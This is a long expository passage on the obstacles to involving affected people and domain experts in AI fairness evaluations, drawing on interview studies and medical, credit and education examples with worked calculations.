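Domain experts are easier to find than affected people, because a hospital, for example, knows who its nurses are. But it is hard to get experts' time. Deng and colleagues cite two studies, by Hine and Barnaghi and by Hopkins and colleagues, in which companies tried and failed to involve domain experts in evaluating a model. The in-house teams were keen to work with them, but the schedules didn't match and there was too little money to recruit. In other studies, doctors and pharmacists could rarely attend several sessions.

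Even when a doctor is available, privacy and compliance rules may prevent them from seeing the data. Every healthcare study in the review found that developers had trouble sharing internal data with clinicians for this reason. A team testing the consultation summariser could write fictional consultations for the doctor to check. These would be safe to share, but they would leave out anything the team hadn't thought of, such as a patient who mentions night pain while putting on a coat.

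Even so, labs seem to find experts easier to deal with than the public. Interviewees mentioned consulting people outside the company, generally domain experts, to Groves and colleagues more often than any other method. Two said that companies often assemble subject experts instead of laypeople.

### When people have reason to refuse

Some communities are tired of being asked to take part in research and consultation. Partnership on AI points to a long history in which organisations expected marginalised communities to give their time and labour for nothing, and warns that more engagement of this kind could deepen inequality. This history doesn't show how often people refuse AI companies for this reason, but fatigue could easily build up. If ten teams each want 100 participants from an association with 300 members, the average member takes part more than three times, while each team thinks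 it has made one reasonable request. Paying participants addresses the unpaid labour, but it does less for someone who told the last company what was wrong and saw nothing change.

For other people, contact may be dangerous. One organisation in the study by Do-Ngoc and Carmel runs a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation, and its designers assumed that a user might have "an abuser looking over their shoulder". The chatbot has a button for leaving quickly, requires no account, doesn't collect IP addresses and resets after two hours without activity. These precautions also rule out most methods of fairness evaluation. An evaluator can't tell which groups the users belong to or contact them later to ask whether the advice helped. Even if an evaluator could send a follow-up message, the abuser might see it first.

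The organisation developed the chatbot with people who had lived experience, which is probably the best course available. Survivors who can safely join a project know the danger well, but their situation differs from that of someone still under another person's control. Reaching survivors through a support organisation also carries risks. Another interviewee described charities that emailed spreadsheets of survivors' details without adequate safeguards because they lacked the knowledge and equipment to do better. An AI team that asked such a charity for a list of possible participants could make this worse. Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not interview any survivors, so their evidence about the risks to survivors comes from professionals.

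These professionals also struggled to reach affected people, despite their commitment to the cause. One built a prototype tool for assessing the risk of forced labour at sea and wanted to spend time with the people who would use it or be affected by it. The fellowship that supported the work provided no resources, connections or mandate for this. The developer lost motivation, and the prototype remains unfinished.

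### What a larger budget would change

A bigger grant would have given that developer the resources and, with time, might have helped it build some connections. But a mandate has to come from an organisation willing to let outsiders change its plans. Most of the other obstacles are similar, in that money can help with part of the problem and the rest depends on the organisation's willingness to change.

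| Obstacle | What money can buy | What it can't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a small group | Staff to search, fees, interpreters | A sample free of selection |
| Missing skills | People who have done community work | A shortcut to the community's trust |
| Experts' time | Fees, and cover for their shifts | Permission to show them patients' data |
| No clear owner | A permanent post | Managers who act on what its holder reports |
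| Distance from affected people | The customer's costs in forwarding invitations | The customer's consent |
| Secrecy | A secure place to test | Managers' willingness to let outsiders in |
| Missing group labels | Privacy technology | People's willingness to identify themselves |
| General-purpose products | Tests of more uses | Knowledge of uses nobody has thought of |
| Danger to participants | Support workers, safe premises | Safe contact with everyone |

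The right-hand column shows why some researchers doubt that individual teams can do much. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), another interview study, concludes that practitioners can make small advances but that participatory ideals are currently "structurally unachievable". Its examples of necessary changes include regulation and how technology companies get consent to use people's data, neither of which practitioners control.

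Individual projects can sometimes reach the people they need if they have enough time. A team in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study built a screening tool for workers who might be victims of exploitation, and one of its researchers said that meeting real users could quickly change the direction of the work. The team considered collecting workers' photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team decided that photographs would put workers at too much risk. The researcher attributed the fieldwork to the "luxury of time" at a research institute. A commercial team with a launch date seldom has that much time, and it will usually run its evaluation without the workers if it can't reach them before the launch.

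## How missing people change the design of an evaluation

A team that goes ahead without affected people still has to choose a metric, groups and data, and it makes those choices with whatever knowledge it has. Madaio and colleagues saw this happen when they took ten teams from three technology companies through the five decisions. They first interviewed a product manager from each team. Each team then designed an evaluation for one part of its own product in two 90-minute video workshops, held two to six weeks apart. The thirty-three participants included data scientists, developers and designers.

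Of the seven teams that went on to the workshops, six worked on language technology: finding skills in CVs, predicting text, running a chatbot, summarising documents, summarising meetings and grouping similar texts. The seventh built a fraud detector. The researchers encouraged everyone to continue the design between the two workshops, but no team had discussed it again by the second.

The study has clear limits. Participants volunteered, and the researchers found some of them through message boards about AI fairness, so these teams probably cared about the subject more than most. The teams designed evaluations, but the study did not observe them running any. It also had no comparison teams that worked with affected people. The study can therefore show how practitioners reason when those people are missing, but not how common each problem is or how much better the same teams would have done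 with them. It predates ChatGPT, but later studies of practice, most of them just as small, suggest that much of what it found still holds.

### The customer's metric

A few teams could reuse a standard metric such as word error rate, but most had no standard metric to use. One of the text-prediction teams normally counted how often people accepted its suggestions. A manager there objected that usage does not measure success. Someone who finds typing painful might accept a clumsy suggestion that a fast typist would reject, so two groups could have the same acceptance rate while one sends worse messages. The team had created measures of output quality and of how catastrophic a failure is. Four of the seven teams struggled to agree on whether to use such new metrics or their usual ones.

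The fraud-detection team had the sharpest conflict. Those with a stake in its product were the people whose payments it might wrongly block, the companies that ran the money-transfer platforms, and the local government auditors who checked the platforms' transactions. The people responsible for catching fraud wanted the model to be as strict as possible. The business side wanted a more flexible model because it didn't want to treat almost every client as a fraudster. According to one team member, the dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team eventually got the two sides to meet and agree on overall performance.

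That agreement didn't cover fairness, and nobody whose payment the system might block had taken part. When the workshop turned to fairness, the team found it couldn't settle on a metric without going back to its stakeholders. Its technical manager thought the choice belonged to the customer, which was the platform company: "in our case the customer defines what is the best metric".

The platform's wish for flexibility also helped honest senders, since both lose when the detector blocks a good payment. But a company can be satisfied with a low overall false alarm rate even when the rate for one community is high. Suppose the platform accepts false alarms on 1% of honest payments. Out of 100,000 honest payments, one community sends 2,000, and the detector blocks 200 of those. It blocks 800 of the other 98,000. The overall rate is 1%, but it is 10% for the community and about 0.8% for everyone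 else.

Counting payments also understates what happens to a person. If someone in that community sends money home twice a month, and each payment carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one block in a year is

1 − 0.9²⁴ = 92%,

compared with about 18% for other senders. A sender might have proposed counting the people who have a payment blocked at least once a year, or the days until the platform releases the money. The platform, which sees a stream of payments, has less reason to think of either.

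Even if the team had invited a few senders, it would still have needed to explain false-alarm rates clearly before asking anyone to choose between them. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) cites work by Binns and colleagues in which members of the public interpreted the same metric differently depending on the explanation they received.

More recent practitioners also improvise their metrics. One practitioner interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues gave a chatbot the same query in test cases for Christians and for Muslims, and judged it fair if the results were equal. This test would catch a chatbot that is rude to only one group, but would pass one that serves both badly. It also can't cover a question that only one group asks, such as how a person with diabetes should fast during Ramadan. A Muslim patient or a diabetes nurse could have suggested that question.

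Even with a suitable metric, someone has to decide what counts as a bad result. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who test products built on language models for text that demeans a social group or ignores its existence. One described getting a number and then having to decide "when will this number become problematic?"

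### Groups the team can think of

The teams that Madaio and colleagues studied usually dealt only with customers and users. Because they had no way to reach anyone else, participants suggested drawing on their colleagues' experiences and identities to choose groups. But a manager on a text-prediction team pointed out that the harms the team looked for depended on who was on the team, and might not match the harms that people outside it were experiencing.

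Team members' own experience is useful. A developer with a regional accent will probably think of accents before anyone else does. Without such a developer, the team may leave the accent off its list of groups and won't notice the omission. Madaio and colleagues want companies to hire from a wider range of backgrounds, though they warn that a company may ignore, tokenise or dismiss the employees it expects to speak for a marginalised group.

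Participants knew whom they were missing. One said the team needed experts, or people with lived experience, to identify harms to non-binary people and to speakers of underrepresented dialects. Several asked instead for company-wide guidance, including a list of demographic factors that every team must consider. Each team could then adapt the list to its product rather than start from nothing. But whoever writes the list faces the same problem on a larger scale. A list drawn up with the United States in mind might include race and leave out caste, which matters a great deal in India. Madaio and colleagues also doubt that guidance from companies that put high-value customers first would reflect the needs of marginalised groups.

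Affected non-users are especially easy to overlook, because a team that thinks about its own colleagues tends to imagine them using the product. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm. Users were harmed in 35% of the incidents, and members of the public were harmed in 39%. The public here means people going about ordinary civic life with no alternative, such as walking down a street or crossing a border. An incident could fall into both categories. These are not the true rates of harm, because the database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, but they suggest that a team which lists only kinds of user could miss a large share of the people who get hurt.

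### Launching everywhere at once

Participants from every team told Madaio and colleagues that they felt pressure to expand into new countries and regions. A product manager on the document-summarising team said that the team was moving as fast as it could and did not have the luxury of supporting one place and one language at a time.

Expanding to more countries makes it harder to choose which groups to evaluate, because disadvantage differs from place to place. An accent that marks a speaker as poor in one country may sound prestigious in another. If a team needs four weeks of interviews to learn which groups matter in one country, it would need 80 weeks for twenty countries. With three months until launch, it could cover three countries and would have to reuse the groups it already had in the other seventeen.

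Companies often divide markets or languages into tiers and launch in the most valuable ones first. This could give a team time to test in one place and learn from it before moving on, but participants said launches followed business opportunities and did not appear to depend on fairness results. Launching before a proper test can harm people, but one manager worried that delay can too. If a product makes people more productive and speakers of a third-tier language get it two years late, the gap between them and English speakers grows in the meantime.

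Evaluations still tend to favor English. Several of the practitioners whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed in 2024 lived in countries where English is not the main language, yet they focused on evaluating systems in English. One, who spoke a European language with few digital resources, had considered building a test in that language but decided against it because few people were likely to adopt it.

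Public data is skewed in the same way. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from a large public dataset of chatbot use and compared their languages with those of internet users worldwide.

| Language | Share of internet users | Conversations expected in 600 | Conversations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9% | 155 | 458 |
| Chinese | 19.4% | 116 | 11 |
| Arabic | 5.2% | 31 | 1 |
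| Hindi | 4.8% | 29 | 1 |
| Indonesian | 4.3% | 26 | 1 |

Internet users are not the same population as chatbot users, so some of the difference may reflect who uses chatbots rather than whom the dataset missed. Either way, a team that relies on this sample for a fairness evaluation has only one conversation from which to learn what Hindi speakers ask.

A common remedy is to translate an English test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes translated English datasets into nine languages and had native speakers check the translations. Native speakers also reviewed the scores a language model gave the answers, and could note anything unusual. This is much better than testing only in English, but the speakers who check a translation are working on questions someone else wrote.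 If the English dataset has no question about a local insult or form of discrimination, an accurate translation won't have one either.

Data collected in one country may also misrepresent people who are given the same group label in another. One practitioner interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues had used a US image dataset for a project in Ecuador and found that it did not match Black people there, and the model kept making mistakes on them. An evaluation that used American photographs labelled "Black" could have given a good score to a model that performed poorly on Black Ecuadorians.

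### Data from colleagues

In the study by Madaio and colleagues, privacy rules kept several teams from using their customers' demographic data, and many teams had little experience collecting such data themselves. The CV team would also have had to change its software or its data-sharing agreements with customers. A manager on the document-summarising team said it barely had access to any data and would "take anything that we can get".

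Three of the seven teams therefore considered asking their own company's employees to volunteer demographic details and, in some cases, samples of their messages. Employees are easy to reach, and the company can ask for their consent directly. But participants recognized that this data would be mostly in English and would come from "people who type like us, talk like us".

When staff stand in for customers, some groups can also nearly disappear from the data. Suppose 10% of a speech recogniser's customers have a regional accent, but only 1% of the company's staff do. If 500 employees volunteer, about five will have the accent. Those five also work at a technology company, may talk to speech recognisers every day, and may have learned to speak in a way that the software recognises. Their recordings would be labelled with the correct accent but would provide little evidence of how well the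 software works for a retired customer with the same accent who is phoning a bank.

None of the teams thought colleagues were an ideal sample, but for the meeting-summary team, asking them seemed the only way to proceed until the company resolved its privacy questions. Testing on colleagues can still expose a fault, because a recogniser that fails five colleagues with the accent will probably fail customers too. However, a good result for those five doesn't prove that the recogniser works for everyone who shares their accent.

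### Four ways of choosing whom to test

Every team named more groups than one evaluation could cover, so the researchers asked each team how it would choose. Participants argued about this more than about any other part of the workshops and reached little agreement. They suggested four criteria for prioritizing groups: how severe the harm seemed, how easily the team could collect data or fix the problem, how much bad publicity a failure would bring, and how much the group was worth to the business.

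#### Severity

Severity looks like the fairest of these, but the teams had no way to measure it, so they would have had to guess. One participant suggested multiplying the harm by the number of users it affected. A simple version of this calculation multiplies the number of users by the share who experience a failure and by a severity rating for each failure. The table applies it to two invented groups. The middle column uses the team's guess at how severe a failure is for Group B, and the last column uses a rating from members of Group B.

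| | Group A | Group B, team's guess | Group B, members' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who experience a failure | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Severity of a failure | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Score | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Score per member | 0.02 | 1 | 3 |

With the team's guess, Group A scores twice as high and goes first, even though the harm per member is 50 times greater in Group B. Madaio and colleagues call this kind of reasoning majoritarian, because it can favour large groups over small ones that are worse off. The members' own rating reverses the order. The order changes at a severity of 10, so the decision depends on a number that the team guessed and nobody in Group B has seen.

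The team is choosing whom to test, and its ordinary testing already covers Group A. About 99% of users belong to Group A, so the overall failure rate of 2.2% is almost the same as Group A's own and doesn't reveal the failures in Group B. There is a case for using totals when choosing which group's problem to fix. If the team could fix only one and both fixes took the same resources, helping Group A might remove more harm overall.

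The total also depends on how the team divides people into groups. If it split Group A into three equal age bands, each would score about 6,700, and Group B would rank first even though no one's experience had changed. The harm may also reduce the number of users. If half of Group B gave up on the product because it failed so often, the group's score would drop from 10,000 to 5,000, and it would look less urgent because the product had served it badly. People who are affected by the product but don't use it wouldn't count at all.

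Several experiments have tested whether outsiders can guess severity. In *STAR* (2024), people read conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a language model into hate speech or stereotypes. Members of the group concerned judged that the model had broken the rules in 45% of cases, and outsiders in 30%. Group members were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than group members to content about Asian people, but higher ones to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Asking Group B might therefore lower its severity rating instead of tripling it.

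Some identities are more clearly linked than others to how people rate bias. Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, showed image search results to 2,197 people. Belonging to a marginalised gender or sexual-orientation group was linked to people's ratings, but belonging to a marginalised race did not show a similar pattern. Personal experience of discrimination also mattered, as did having friends or relatives in a marginalised group, so colleagues with such friends or relatives may be better than others at guessing how affected people would rate bias.

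*Beyond Bias Detection* found that when non-experts assessed public-sector AI systems, their risk ratings were in line with the severity that experts had assigned. This is somewhat reassuring for teams that can reach only laypeople, because it suggests that ordinary people can tell a serious risk from a trivial one. It doesn't show that the people at risk would agree with either group.

Adding a few affected people to a panel may not help if the team averages the answers. Suppose nine outsiders rate a failure in Group B at 5 and one member rates it at 15. The average is 6, which is below the tipping point of 10, so Group A still goes first. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that a majority vote can erase the judgement of the people most exposed to a harm, and recommends preserving disagreement where appropriate. A team could do that by reporting both ratings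 and explaining which one it used.

#### Ease

Three of the seven teams talked about starting with the problems they could fix most easily. A participant on a text-prediction team gave the example of British English, which the team had dealt with quickly. But speakers of British English were unlikely to have had especially poor results, and society does not generally marginalise them. The participant recognised this later in the workshops.

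The people who are easiest to test with are not always those who are already well served. The CV team gave its highest priority to people who dictate their CVs, partly because it was already working with a group on accessibility. A company that has built a relationship with a disadvantaged community will find it easier to test with that community next time, but most companies' existing relationships are with their customers.

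Five of the 12 practitioners interviewed by Harvey and colleagues said they often gave low priority to measuring a harm when they could not see in advance how to reduce it. One explained that there are only so many hours in a week. This is a sensible way to use an engineer's time, but the harms a team doesn't know how to fix may be the ones it understands least, perhaps because it has never met the people who experience them. Setting priorities this way also assumes that the only possible response is a technical fix. A company that found a harm it couldn't remove could still warn people about it, or decide not to launch the product where the harm was likely.

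#### Publicity

Other participants asked how a failure would look in a newspaper headline or whether it might go viral. These questions sometimes led them to focus on a marginalised group. When the text-prediction team discussed British English, one member ranked speakers of African American English higher because the harm to them would be more severe and would likely do more damage to the company's reputation. A team choosing by ease alone would have picked the British speakers.

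Publicity does less for people whom journalists and social media users seldom notice. A screenshot of an offensive chatbot can embarrass a company within hours, but a person whose payment is blocked has nothing so striking to show and may not want strangers to know about their finances. Fear of headlines also leads teams to look for failures that resemble past ones. Several teams mentioned well-known cases at other companies, such as Amazon's biased recruitment tool, which are a poor guide to harms that have never made the news.

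Reputation still shapes what AI developers test. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* includes interviews with ten developers in September 2025. Some said that companies pay close attention to toxic output because it threatens their reputation, and much less to bias or unequal performance, which threaten it less. One said bias was "something we downplay" given the political climate. In 2021 the teams expected a biased product to bring bad publicity, but a company may now worry that talking about bias at all will do so.

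The same study scored 186 reports that developers published with new models, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. The average score for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 the next quarter. These averages are noisy because each of those quarters had only four to 22 models, but the researchers also found a decline when they compared successive models from individual companies, including Meta, Google and Anthropic. The scores cover only what developers report, and a company can test for bias without publishing the results.

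#### Market value

The fourth ground was customer and market needs. The fraud team expected a company that talks only about business performance to prioritize the groups most valuable to it. A manager on a text-prediction team objected to the company calling itself "customer obsessed" if that meant asking white men in corporate America which features they wanted.

A group's low market value tends to reinforce itself. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a certain accent, few of them will buy it. The company then sees little demand and has no commercial reason to test their speech, so the recogniser keeps working badly for them. The company could break this cycle by treating low sales in a group as a possible sign of poor performance, but it would have to talk to people who aren't its customers to check whether that was the cause.

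In the 2025 interviews for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, one developer said that evaluations often run only if they help people adopt the product, directly affect business metrics, or are required by regulation.

### Evidence before funding

The teams in the study by Madaio and colleagues also needed money for data collection, labelling and staff time, and one manager said there was no budget for any extra testing. To get a budget, the teams expected to have to show senior managers that their product treated some groups worse than others, but they needed the evaluation to find that out. This frustrated several teams.

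The CV team's manager could list what might go wrong without an evaluation, but had no example of a team that had measured a gap and then closed it by collecting a little more data and adjusting the model. The team feared that, without more evidence, the list of possible harms would not secure the funds.

The circle is hardest on communities with no contact with the company. A large customer's complaint is evidence, and somebody will probably find the money to investigate it. But when a detector blocks the payments of people who have nowhere to complain, managers see no sign of a problem and may assume there isn't one.

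Some practitioners who lack funds attach fairness work to something the company already pays for. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) call this "piggybacking" in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, which draws on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. Some of the participants added fairness questions to privacy assessments or expressed fairness in the kind of numbers developers were used to. This gets some work done that would otherwise not happen, but participants worried that it could compromise their aims in the long run. A fairness test that must fit an existing metric will leave out whatever that metric doesn't capture, such as how long a blocked sender waits for the money.

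A small pilot could provide the first evidence more cheaply. Suppose the product fails for 2% of people in general and a team tests it with 50 members of Group B. If Group B were no different, the team would expect one failure, and the chance of seeing five or more would be about 0.3%. If the true rate in Group B is 20%, the team would expect ten failures and would have a 98% chance of seeing at least five. Fifty people are too few to measure a gap this large precisely, but enough to show a manager that it exists. To run the pilot, the team would first have to suspect that Group B was having trouble, then find fifty members willing to take part.

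## What affected people and domain experts each add

A team that works without affected people and domain experts loses something only if they know things that would improve its evaluation. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. The harm a system does depends on the setting in which people use it.
2. Affected people and domain experts know things about that setting that developers don't.
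3. What they know would change the evaluation.
4. The changed evaluation would be a better one.

The third premise has the most evidence behind it. The fourth has the least, although the argument fails without it.

### When a difference is unfair

A system can give two people different answers and still treat both fairly. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) tested Med-PaLM 2, a Google language model for medical questions, partly with pairs of questions that differed only in a detail about the patient. Where a patient lives may change the most likely diagnosis, and a good answer should then change too. An estimate of kidney function, however, should stay the same whatever the patient's race. A test that counted every changed answer as bias would wrongly flag the change in diagnosis. The researchers therefore had raters decide whether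 the ideal answers to the two questions differed before they judged the model's answers.

Some harms can be recognised without local knowledge. A racial slur from a chatbot is offensive almost everywhere, and a developer can search for slurs with a standard list. Local knowledge matters most when the harm comes from what happens after the output. A fraud detector's false alarm may delay one sender by an hour and cause another to miss the month's rent, even though the payment record looks the same for both.

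### What only the speaker knows

Sometimes evaluators don't know what a person meant, and that person is the best source. Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter The Chat*, studied an automated measure of how students talk in maths lessons. Educators had helped to define categories such as "question", "claim" and "off-task". Six current and former educators then labelled five transcripts containing 41,196 utterances. The researchers used these labels to check GPT-5.1, the language model that would label new transcripts.

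The usual check is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that the educators agree with) and recall (the share of the educators' labels that the model finds). For off-task talk, precision was 73.4% and recall 92.1%, so

F1 = 2 × 0.734 × 0.921 ÷ (0.734 + 0.921) ≈ 0.82.

The lead researcher then observed an eighth-grade class in a large US city seven times, interviewed four of its students, and showed each of them the model's labels for their own conversations. The students agreed with most of the labels. But one student, Ximena, had said while working on a problem that maths made her angry, and the model had marked the remark as off-task. She said she had been "talking about math but not in a good way". Another student, Diego, had said he felt the answer was 28 "for some reason", which the model labelled as both a claim and a disagreement. Diego said it was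 a guess and asked, "There's no guess?" The educators hadn't included a category for guesses.

A better model would not have solved Diego's problem. Even a perfect F1 score only means that the model reproduces the educators' labels, and the educators had no label for guessing. (The model also labelled Diego's counting aloud as a claim. That was an ordinary mistake, because the educators' own definitions separate the two.)

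If a school used this measure to compare how much students take part, those who guess aloud or complain about the work could look less engaged than they are. The researchers did not test whether this happens more to some groups than to others. The study covered four students in one classroom, who joined after the researchers had settled the categories. Students also have a reason to deny being off-task, so an evaluator should check the conversation before accepting such an objection.

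Ximena's case shows the difference between lived experience and professional knowledge. Educators may want to know whether a remark moves the group towards a solution, and a complaint about maths usually doesn't. Ximena knew that she was complaining about the problem in front of her. She and the educators can both be right, and a separate category for frustration with the task would record what each of them knows. Whether Diego was guessing depends on what he had in mind, so his word on that should count for more than a teacher's. People who have studied many classrooms are better placed than Diego to judge whether guessing aloud helps students learn.

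The same division applies to the consultation summariser. A patient might spot twenty omissions in a summary without knowing which are dangerous, so an evaluator also needs to hear from a doctor.

### How people without AI training judge fairness

In two studies led from the University of Glasgow, members of the public made the decisions that AI specialists usually make. For *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people with no training in AI and analysed the answers of 26. Each spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a model that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The model was built from a standard German dataset of 1,000 applicants, with 20 pieces of information, or "features", about each. Participants chose the features on which the model should not discriminate, picked a fairness metric for each, and said how much unfairness they would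 accept. They could then reorder their priorities.

Three of the metrics matter most here. Demographic parity requires the model to give good ratings to the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires this only among people who really are good risks. Counterfactual fairness, as the researchers defined it, requires an applicant's rating to stay the same if only one entry on the application, such as gender, changes.

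| Decision | Usual specialist practice | The 26 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Features to check | Age, gender and foreign-worker status | Six on average; 19 of the 20 chosen at least once |
| Metric | Often demographic parity | Nobody chose it; counterfactual fairness was the most common, with 31 of 128 choices |
| Same metric for every feature? | Usually | 6 said yes, 20 varied it |
| Unfairness accepted | 10% or 20% | Averages of 3% to 6% for four common pairings |

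Participants most often chose gender and foreign-worker status (21 each), followed by age (20). But 15 also chose whether the applicant had given a telephone number, which one called "just nonsense", and 12 chose the number of dependents. These participants were asking for protection from judgements based on irrelevant information, a wider concern than discrimination against legally protected groups.

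Luo and colleagues did not test any specialists. They took the middle column from earlier papers, so they compared people in a two-hour interview with habits described in the literature. The figures for accepted unfairness are also only loosely comparable. The 20% comes from a legal benchmark on ratios. If 80% of men get a good rating, at least 64% of women must too. A participant who accepted 5% under counterfactual fairness was limiting the share of applicants whose rating changes when one entry changes.

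The researchers also decided which ideas of fairness would count. They excluded four of the 30 participants for judging the model by the information it used to predict repayment instead of by its results for different groups. They also dropped part of three other participants' answers for a similar reason. This made the analysis simpler but removed a view that was common among participants.

In the second study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), Luo, Ghanta and colleagues asked 18 people to say in their own words what fairness meant, using the same credit dataset. The researchers then explained eight existing metrics as examples and helped participants turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. When the software couldn't handle an idea, a researcher wrote the code during the session. Participants saw immediately whether the model met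 their criteria.

| Type of criterion | Criteria | People who made one |
|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | 8 |
| Existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new measure of the model's results | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model uses information | 18 | 12 |

Rules about the use of information were the largest category. Some participants wanted the lender to train the model without gender or telephone numbers, and others would allow them as long as they had no effect. One wanted credit history to matter most.

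Participants also changed which groups were compared. Specialists who use this dataset usually treat people under 25 as the age group to protect, but one participant added people over 65. Another compared unskilled workers with everyone else, which would reveal a gap that tests by age or gender are not designed to find. Three wanted to know how often the model rejects people who are good risks, regardless of group.

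These results support the third premise well, but their support for the second is less clear because few participants drew on experience of the harm. In the study of criteria, Luo and colleagues found that 13 of the 18 participants tried to imagine what other people might face, often relying on common knowledge about discrimination. Only five, including an immigrant who had been rejected before, reasoned from their own disadvantages. Of the 30 people recruited for the earlier study, 16 had never applied for a loan, and 29 had a university degree.

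The participants also knew little about the setting that produced the data, which dates from 1994 or earlier. Whether having a telephone number separates rich applicants from poor ones depends on the country and the decade. People in Glasgow in the 2020s had no particular reason to know what it meant for a borrower in Germany when the data was collected, though someone who had applied for credit there might have known. The two studies are therefore better evidence of what members of the public value than of what affected people know.

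### What physicians, equity experts and consumers flag

In the medical study, Pfohl and colleagues compared how three groups judged Med-PaLM 2's answers to a mixture of ordinary health questions and questions written to provoke bias. The groups were 11 physicians, nine health-equity experts (who work on unfair differences in people's health), and 262 members of the public from US survey panels (whom the researchers call consumers). The table covers the 238 answers that all three groups rated.

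| | Physicians | Equity experts | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings that reported bias | 8% | 22% | 43% |
| Answers called biased after a majority vote | 4 | 19 | 50 |

A company that asked only physicians would conclude that fewer than 2% of the answers were biased, compared with 21% if it asked consumers. The choice of rater also affected a comparison between models. On ordinary health questions, physicians saw no difference in bias between Med-PaLM 2 and its predecessor in 96% of cases. Equity experts preferred Med-PaLM 2 in 19% of cases and its predecessor in 2%, so they saw an improvement that the physicians mostly missed.

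The gap between the two kinds of experts varied across question sets. On seven other sets, all designed to expose bias, physicians reported bias in 14% of answers and equity experts in 13%. Five of the nine equity experts also had medical training, so the comparison does not fully separate the two kinds of expertise.

Consumers may have flagged more answers because they had a wider range of experience, or because they were cautious about medical statements they couldn't check. Pfohl and colleagues mention both possibilities but could not tell which was right, because they had no independent record of which answers were biased. People within each group also tended to flag different answers. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, physicians scored 0.09, equity experts 0.12 and consumers 0.02. Alpha can be low even when people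 agree on most items, if nearly all the ratings are the same. That could explain some of the physicians' low score, but it explains less of the consumers', because their ratings were split almost evenly.

One set of nine questions did have known wrong answers, because other researchers had written it to test for false beliefs about race in medicine. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a misconception that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. If each expert has a one-in-five chance of noticing such an error, the chance that a panel of three misses it altogether is

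0.8³ = 51%,

and a panel of ten would still miss it 11% of the time. Most raters also failed to flag answers that recommended kidney calculators with an adjustment for race, although newer guidance favours calculators without one.

Consumers did not rate these nine questions, and most would have had no way of knowing that the claim about skin was false. A team worried about such errors needs someone who knows the research on race in medicine. A general medical or public-health background may not be enough.

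Med-PaLM 2 is an old model, so the rates are weak evidence about today's systems. The direction of the difference also doesn't generalise. In *ModelCitizens*, a more recent comparison, outsiders rated some content as more toxic than group members did. An evaluator therefore can't assume that affected people will always report more harm, or correct for their absence by making the test a little stricter.

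### Experts as data collectors

Hiring experts doesn't guarantee that a team will learn what they know. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, interviewed 68 developers who were building AI for places with few resources. The developers mostly treated their domain experts, who included farmers and radiologists, as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks. When the data was poor, developers blamed the experts, whom they described as corrupt, lazy or non-compliant, and tried to discipline them.

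Interviews with developers are good evidence of how developers see experts, but not of who was at fault for the poor data. In an earlier study of 53 practitioners in India, Africa and the United States, Sambasivan and colleagues found that 92% had experienced chains of problems that began with data. They blamed much of this on common AI development practices that undervalue data quality. If that is right, disciplining a farmer for incomplete records may not address the cause.

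Researchers also use experts narrowly. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024) reviewed 112 publications about building machine-learning systems. It found that researchers often left "expert" undefined, rarely looked for knowledge outside formal education and professional certificates, and tended to use experts for tasks such as labelling data. The review warns that projects can exploit experts as well as communities, particularly when the main goal is a better score.

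A fairness evaluation can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the rail operator's supplier pays an experienced controller to mark 500 old applications as "suitable" or "unsuitable". The controller may know that the best recruits used to come from ambulance dispatch, and that the tool ranks them low because their CVs never mention railways. The supplier's form has no space for this. The supplier gets 500 labels and can truthfully report that it consulted a domain expert, but it still doesn't know which groups to compare.

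Pfohl and colleagues gave some experts a larger role. Before the rating began, a panel of nine specialists in equity and technology discussed which harms earlier tests had missed, and five physicians tried out a draft of the rubric. The final version named six kinds of bias, including failure to challenge a prejudiced question. Raters who used it reported much more bias than raters in an earlier study, who had answered a single question about bias. Some of the increase may have occurred because the new raters were looking only for bias and marked down answers that were simply bad.

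### Disagreement and small numbers

Members of a community can disagree widely about what is fair, so a team might reasonably ask whose view to follow. Among the consumers in the medical study, people aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, and people aged 65 or over in 22%. This 47-point gap is wider than the 35-point gap between consumers and physicians. Black participants reported bias more often than white participants (59% against 37%), and the difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age and gender.

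The make-up of a panel can therefore decide the result. At these rates, a panel with nine people over 65 for every one under 25 would report bias in about 26% of ratings, and a panel with the reverse proportions would report it in 64%. A company that recruits "the public" without checking ages could get almost any figure between the two.

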